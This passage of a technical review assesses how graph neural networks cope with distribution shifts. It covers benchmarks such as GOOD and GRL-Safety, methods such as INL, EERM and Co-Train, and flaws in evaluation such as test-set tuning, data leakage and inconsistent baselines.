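| Graph and property | Covariate, familiar | Covariate, shifted | Loss | Concept, familiar | Concept, shifted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, vocabulary | 70.43 | 64.86 | 5.57 | 66.05 | 64.60 | 1.45 |
| Cora, number of links | 72.27 | 56.30 | 15.97 | 68.71 | 60.54 | 8.17 |
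| ogbn-arxiv, year | 72.69 | 71.08 | 1.61 | 74.76 | 67.32 | 7.44 |
| ogbn-arxiv, number of links | 77.47 | 58.91 | 18.56 | 75.27 | 62.99 | 12.28 |
| Twitch, language | 70.66 | 48.95 | 21.71 | 80.29 | 57.32 | 22.97 |
| WebKB, university | 38.25 | 14.29 | 23.96 | 65.00 | 27.83 | 37.17 |
| CBAS, colour | 89.29 | 76.00 | 13.29 | 89.79 | 82.36 | 7.43 |

The version of Cora used here has 70 classes. CBAS is a random graph with 80 small house-shaped patterns attached. Each node's label indicates whether it belongs to a house and, if so, its position there.

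The losses range from 1.45 to 37.17 points, so "robust to distribution shift" means little unless the shift is named. Shifting the publication year in ogbn-arxiv lowers accuracy by only 1.61 points under covariate shift, so a special training method has almost nothing to recover. The loss is much larger under the concept shift, and larger still when the training papers have many links and the test papers have few.

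Gui and colleagues tested eight alternatives to ordinary training on the node tasks and found that most did about as well. On ogbn-arxiv with the covariate shift in year, ordinary training scored 71.08%, and the seven alternatives that fitted in memory scored between 70.83% and 71.34%. Mixup had the best score in six of the 14 node-level comparisons but also some of the worst, including 64.57% on CBAS under concept shift, nearly 18 points below ordinary training. IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO, which all received the true environments, usually stayed within a point of ordinary training on the larger graphs.

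### Shifts in the structure of the graph

GOOD's node-level shifts are based mostly on node features or other recorded information, such as vocabulary, year or language. Gui and colleagues use only one structural property, the number of links, and only for two citation graphs. Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) criticise this in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*. They also question the division into covariate and concept shifts, because the two usually occur together in practice. Creating either one alone requires knowing which properties determine the label, which only correlate with it and which are unrelated to it. They argue that a designer can know this only for synthetic graphs or features.

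Their alternative needs only the graph itself. They calculate one structural number for each node, sort the nodes by it, train on nodes at one end and test on nodes at the other. They chose three numbers to match ways in which people collect labels:

- Popularity uses PageRank, the share of time that a random walker would spend at a node if it followed links and sometimes jumped to a random node. People often label the most popular pages or papers first.
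- Locality uses a version of PageRank in which the walker always jumps back to the same starting node. Nodes near the start score highest, as when a crawler explores a graph outwards from one page.
- Density uses the local clustering coefficient, $c = 2\gamma/(d(d-1))$, for a node with $d$ neighbours and $\gamma$ edges among those neighbours. A paper with four neighbours and three edges among them has $c = 6/12 = 0.5$.

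The training nodes come from the half of the graph with the highest popularity, locality or density. Bazhenov and colleagues also varied how much of the graph fell outside this familiar range. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate an ordinarily trained GCN was on shifted nodes than on familiar ones, averaged over eight graphs.

| Share of the graph outside the familiar range | Popularity | Locality | Density |
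|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.39 | 13.56 | 5.52 |
| 30% | 3.28 | 4.65 | 6.17 |
| 10% | 6.36 | 1.02 | 10.60 |

When half the graph is outside the familiar range, locality is by far the hardest shift, with a loss of 30.93 points on Amazon-Photo. When only a tenth is outside, locality is the easiest and density the hardest. The wider familiar range covers most regions of the graph, so distance from the start stops mattering, but the remaining test nodes are the most extreme in density. Two studies of a "locality shift" could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its difficulty because they split the graph differently.

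Part of the loss in accuracy under the locality split may also come from changes in class proportions rather than from neighbourhoods. Bazhenov and colleagues found that this split changes the proportions of some classes more than the other two splits do. A network trained on one region of a citation graph gets few examples of papers on subjects that cluster elsewhere, and would do worse on those subjects even if its rule for recognising them were right.

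Six training methods were ranked by accuracy on the shifted nodes of seven of the graphs, with 1 as the best rank. An ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points had an average rank of 2.6 under the popularity shift, 2.3 under the locality shift and 2.0 under the density shift. Mixup's average ranks were 2.1, 2.4 and 3.3. Ordinary training averaged around 4 under each shift, and EERM averaged between 3.3 and 4.3. Neither the ensemble nor Mixup tries to find an invariant part of the graph.

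Simple changes to the architecture also helped. Bazhenov and colleagues replaced the GCN's first message-passing layer with a step that uses only the node's own features, let vectors skip past layers, and combined neighbours the way GraphSAGE does. All three changes keep a node's own information more separate from its neighbours'. Under ordinary training, the new network did better on shifted nodes than the old one in 13 of 21 comparisons and worse in two. Unlike masks and inferred environments, these changes add almost no computation to training.

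These shifts are artificial too, as Bazhenov and colleagues acknowledge, but they resemble some real ones, since older papers in ogbn-arxiv have higher PageRank than recent ones. All the graphs are homophilous, so the results don't cover graphs where most edges join different classes.

### Nodes with few links in 2026

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) updates the tests with GRL-Safety, a benchmark of 12 methods. These include standard graph networks, networks that first train without labels, and "foundation" models that pretrain on many graphs at once. To test a shift in degree, each model trains on the 60% of nodes with the most links, validates on the next 20% and is tested on the 20% with the fewest.

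GraphMAE, which hides some node features during pretraining and learns to reconstruct them, lost the least accuracy on average across six graphs, 6.75 points. Methods that use only the edges lost the most. The loss also varied by graph within a single method. GFT, a foundation model, lost 1.44 points on PubMed, 12.28 on CiteSeer and 17.91 on ogbn-arxiv. Four years earlier, Gui and colleagues' GCN had lost 18.56 points on ogbn-arxiv with a similar split, so newer models had hardly reduced the loss there. On Amazon-ratings, GraphSAGE was 2.89 points more accurate on the nodes with few links.

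A model that loses little accuracy under a shift is not necessarily accurate. On one graph of books, LLaGA, which uses a large language model to read a node's neighbourhood, lost 2.14 points and GraphSAGE lost 2.15, but GraphSAGE was 2.38 points more accurate on the shifted nodes.

The loss also combines two effects, the shift itself and the difficulty of nodes with few links, which may be hard to classify whatever the model trained on. Guo and colleagues separately trained on nodes of every degree and compared accuracy on the fifth of test nodes with the most links and the fifth with the fewest. Most methods did better on the well-linked nodes on Cora, PubMed, WikiCS and a graph of photo products. GFT's gap on WikiCS was 14.58 points without any shift in degree. Measuring the effect of the shift alone would require comparing two models on the same nodes with few links, one trained on well-linked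 nodes and the other on a random sample of the same size. Neither GRL-Safety nor GOOD reports this comparison, so both probably overstate the harm from degree shifts.

To test a shift in time, Guo and colleagues trained on arXiv papers up to 2010 and tested on papers from 2017 onwards. The foundation model OFA lost the least accuracy, 9.61 points. The loss in GOOD for publication year was 1.61 points, which shows how much the loss depends on the distance between the training and test periods.

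### Adding a representation learned without labels

A network trained without labels has no incentive to learn spurious patterns, although it may keep information that is irrelevant to the task. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning*, combine such a network with one trained on labels. Their first method, Co-Train, trains two separate graph networks together. One learns from the labels and gives each node a vector $z_s$. The other gives a vector $z_{ssl}$ and learns without labels, for example by giving the same node similar vectors in two randomly altered copies of the graph. The final vector is

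$$z = z_s + g \odot z_{ssl}$$

where $g$ holds a weight between 0 and 1 for each entry, which a small network computes from both vectors. This looks like a mask, but it controls how much of the second representation to add and makes no attempt to separate invariant information from variant information.

Their second method, Dual-Space Retrieval, classifies a new node by comparing it with the training nodes. For ogbn-arxiv, it averages the vectors of each class's training nodes and picks the class whose average is most similar to the new node's vector. It does this for both representations and combines the results. An optional smoothing step first averages each node's vector with its neighbours'.

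Hao and colleagues used the same arXiv periods as Li and colleagues. The table gives percentage accuracy with GraphSAGE and GAT. Co-Train and Retrieval each have two versions, and the table shows the one that uses DGI, a method that trains node vectors to match a summary of the whole graph.

| Method | GraphSAGE, 2014–2016 | GraphSAGE, 2016–2018 | GraphSAGE, 2018–2020 | GAT, 2014–2016 | GAT, 2016–2018 | GAT, 2018–2020 |
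|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.56 | 40.53 | 37.19 | 43.36 | 40.42 | 37.84 |
| EERM | 41.55 | 40.36 | 38.95 | 49.24 | 48.54 | 45.53 |
| Co-Train | 49.77 | 48.20 | 45.18 | 50.62 | 48.72 | 44.95 |
| Retrieval | 43.41 | 43.74 | 41.99 | 48.33 | 47.47 | 45.19 |
| Retrieval with smoothing | 52.01 | 54.15 | 56.66 | 54.21 | 52.09 | 53.86 |

Co-Train is clearly better than ordinary training with both networks. Hao and colleagues write that with GAT it also beats the strongest competitors in all three periods, but EERM scores higher on the newest papers, 45.53% to 44.95%.

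Retrieval with smoothing is, surprisingly, the most accurate method in every column, and with GraphSAGE its accuracy rises as the papers get newer. The representation learned without labels can't be the main reason. When the two representations disagree on more than half the test nodes, as they did on ogbn-arxiv, the method gives the label-trained one a weight of 1 and the other a small fixed weight, which was 0.01 on that dataset. Most of the gain must therefore come from comparing nodes with class averages and from smoothing, which alone raised the GraphSAGE score on the newest papers by 14.67 points. Hao and colleagues found that smoothing makes a node's nearest neighbours more likely to share its label. In a homophilous graph, a user may gain more from better use of the neighbourhood than from discarding its variant part.

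Co-Train's advantage was smaller on some other graphs. On five regional social networks from Twitch, it averaged 60.72 in ROC-AUC with a GCN, against 58.05 for the best competitor. On Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions, its best version averaged an F1 score of 79.79 over nine test periods, against 75.57 for the best competitor. In the last period, every method did poorly, scoring between 47 and 51.

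### How authors choose settings

The fairness of the comparison between INL and its competitors depends partly on how well each method was tuned. Li and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings for INL, using three penalty strengths and three numbers of environments. They tried nine for IRM, 15 for V-REx, 18 for GIL and 35 for EERM, but only four for GroupDRO, where they varied just the number of environments. They kept the remaining settings, such as the number of layers and the length of the vectors, the same as INL's. This would put a method that works best with a deeper network or longer vectors at a disadvantage. Ordinary training has neither a penalty nor environments, so they did no search for it.

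Li and colleagues set aside validation nodes on every graph, but they do not state which nodes they used to choose the hyperparameters. The choice probably mattered little for INL itself, since changing the number of environments or the penalty strength changed its accuracy only slightly on Citeseer and ogbn-arxiv.

The choice of validation data can matter more than the choice of method. Gui and colleagues chose which version of the network to keep from training by its score on either validation nodes like the training nodes or validation nodes from a shifted group. For Twitch under concept shift, ordinary training had a test score of 48.57 with the first kind of validation nodes and 57.32 with the second, a gain of 8.75 points. For ogbn-arxiv under concept shift in year, the gain was 1.62 points. Someone using a model on next year's papers has no labelled papers from next year to validate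 on, so benchmarks that supply shifted validation nodes make the task easier than it is in practice.

Some authors choose settings by accuracy on the test set. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, read the released code of recent methods that use large language models to classify graph nodes. These methods are a different family from INL, but they are evaluated on the same datasets in similar ways. One team's code picked the learning rate and another setting by the highest average test accuracy. Podstawski repeated that procedure with simpler networks, and it raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most. That bias is much smaller than INL's leads, but larger than many of the differences between methods on GOOD.

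### Which nodes the model has seen

Two accuracies on the same test papers are not comparable if one model had access to those papers during training, even without their labels. INL's test nodes were absent during training, but Dual-Space Retrieval, as published, needs a set of unlabelled test nodes to weight its two representations, so it can't classify a single new paper.

In GRL-Safety, the pretrained models learn from nine graphs, four of which (Cora, PubMed, ogbn-arxiv and WikiCS) are also test graphs. GraphMAE and the foundation models had therefore probably seen the text and links of the test nodes, while the standard graph networks trained only on the task. This might explain part of GraphMAE's small drop in accuracy under degree shift, because pretraining could have helped it adapt to nodes with few links. It can't explain the whole pattern, since several models with the same advantage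 lost more accuracy than GraphMAE.

Training on test labels is much more serious. Podstawski found released code that drew nodes from the test pool and retrained a graph network on those nodes' true labels, though it isn't clear whether the published results came from that code.

### Baselines that change from paper to paper

Li and colleagues gave IRM and V-REx random environments, but this probably made little difference, since both methods also gained almost nothing on GOOD with true environment labels. EERM's scores are a bigger concern.

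With GAT on ogbn-arxiv, EERM scored 45.99%, 45.32% and 42.01% over three test periods in Li and colleagues' experiments, and 49.24%, 48.54% and 45.53% in Hao and colleagues' experiments, which used the same training and test periods. INL scored 50.37%, 49.12% and 45.35% with GAT. It leads EERM by 3.3 to 4.4 points using Li and colleagues' EERM results. Using Hao and colleagues' results, it leads by 1.13 and 0.58 points in the first two periods and trails by 0.18 in the last. We can't conclude that the two methods are equal, since the two teams may have used different settings, and ordinary training scored about three points lower in Hao and colleagues' experiments. But EERM's scores differ by more than three points between the two papers, which is too much variation to support INL's lead of about four points.

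Some papers also reuse published scores without rerunning the method. Hao and colleagues' EERM scores with GraphSAGE match those that Wu and colleagues published in 2022 to two decimal places in all three periods, so they probably took them from that paper. Their scores for ordinary training differ from Wu and colleagues', so the EERM and baseline scores may come from different setups. Podstawski found a clearer case, in which all 32 baseline scores in one part of a table were identical to those in an earlier paper. Podstawski also compared papers that used the same split of PubMed and found that one reported 94.23% for a method called GraphGPT and another reported 81.76%. This difference of 12.5 points is larger than most of the gains reported in this field.

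Li and colleagues did not compare INL with a tuned, inexpensive method such as Correct & Smooth, and weak baselines can make a new method look good. Correct & Smooth makes predictions from word counts, then corrects and smooths them along the edges. On 24 tasks, Podstawski tuned this and other inexpensive methods on the validation nodes and compared them with the best published result from a method that uses a large language model. Correct & Smooth was a median of 2.3 points behind, and it came within three points or did better on 15 of the 24 tasks. The published results were still significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where a test was possible, so some of their gains are real.

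### Many runs on a few graphs

Repeating an experiment with different random seeds shows whether a result depends on luck in training, but not whether it would hold on another graph. da Costa and Modenesi (2026) demonstrate this in *GRAPHNETZ* with four standard networks: GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and a graph transformer. They trained each network with ten seeds and compared pairs of networks on the same seeds, correcting for multiple comparisons. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, 10 of the 18 differences were statistically significant.

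They then ranked the four networks on ten very different tasks. GraphSAGE had the best average rank, 2.10, and GAT the worst, 2.90. A difference had to exceed 1.48 to be significant, so none of the four was reliably better than another. This doesn't prove that they are equally good. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so the 0.80 gap between GraphSAGE and GAT would be significant only with about 35 tasks.

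Li and colleagues' results have the same structure. INL came first in all 18 columns, and its narrowest lead, on Amazon-Photo at $r = 1/3$, was about three standard errors over ten runs, so luck in training can't explain the result. But the 18 columns come from only four graphs, two of them built with the same synthetic recipe.

If we average the ranks within each graph first and apply da Costa and Modenesi's test to the seven methods, two methods differ significantly when their average ranks are at least about 4.5 apart. INL's average rank is 1.0, GIL's is about 3.1 and ordinary training's is about 6.0. INL is therefore significantly better than ordinary training but not GIL, even though it beat GIL every time. With four graphs and seven methods, the test can't distinguish a method that always comes first from one that usually comes second or third.
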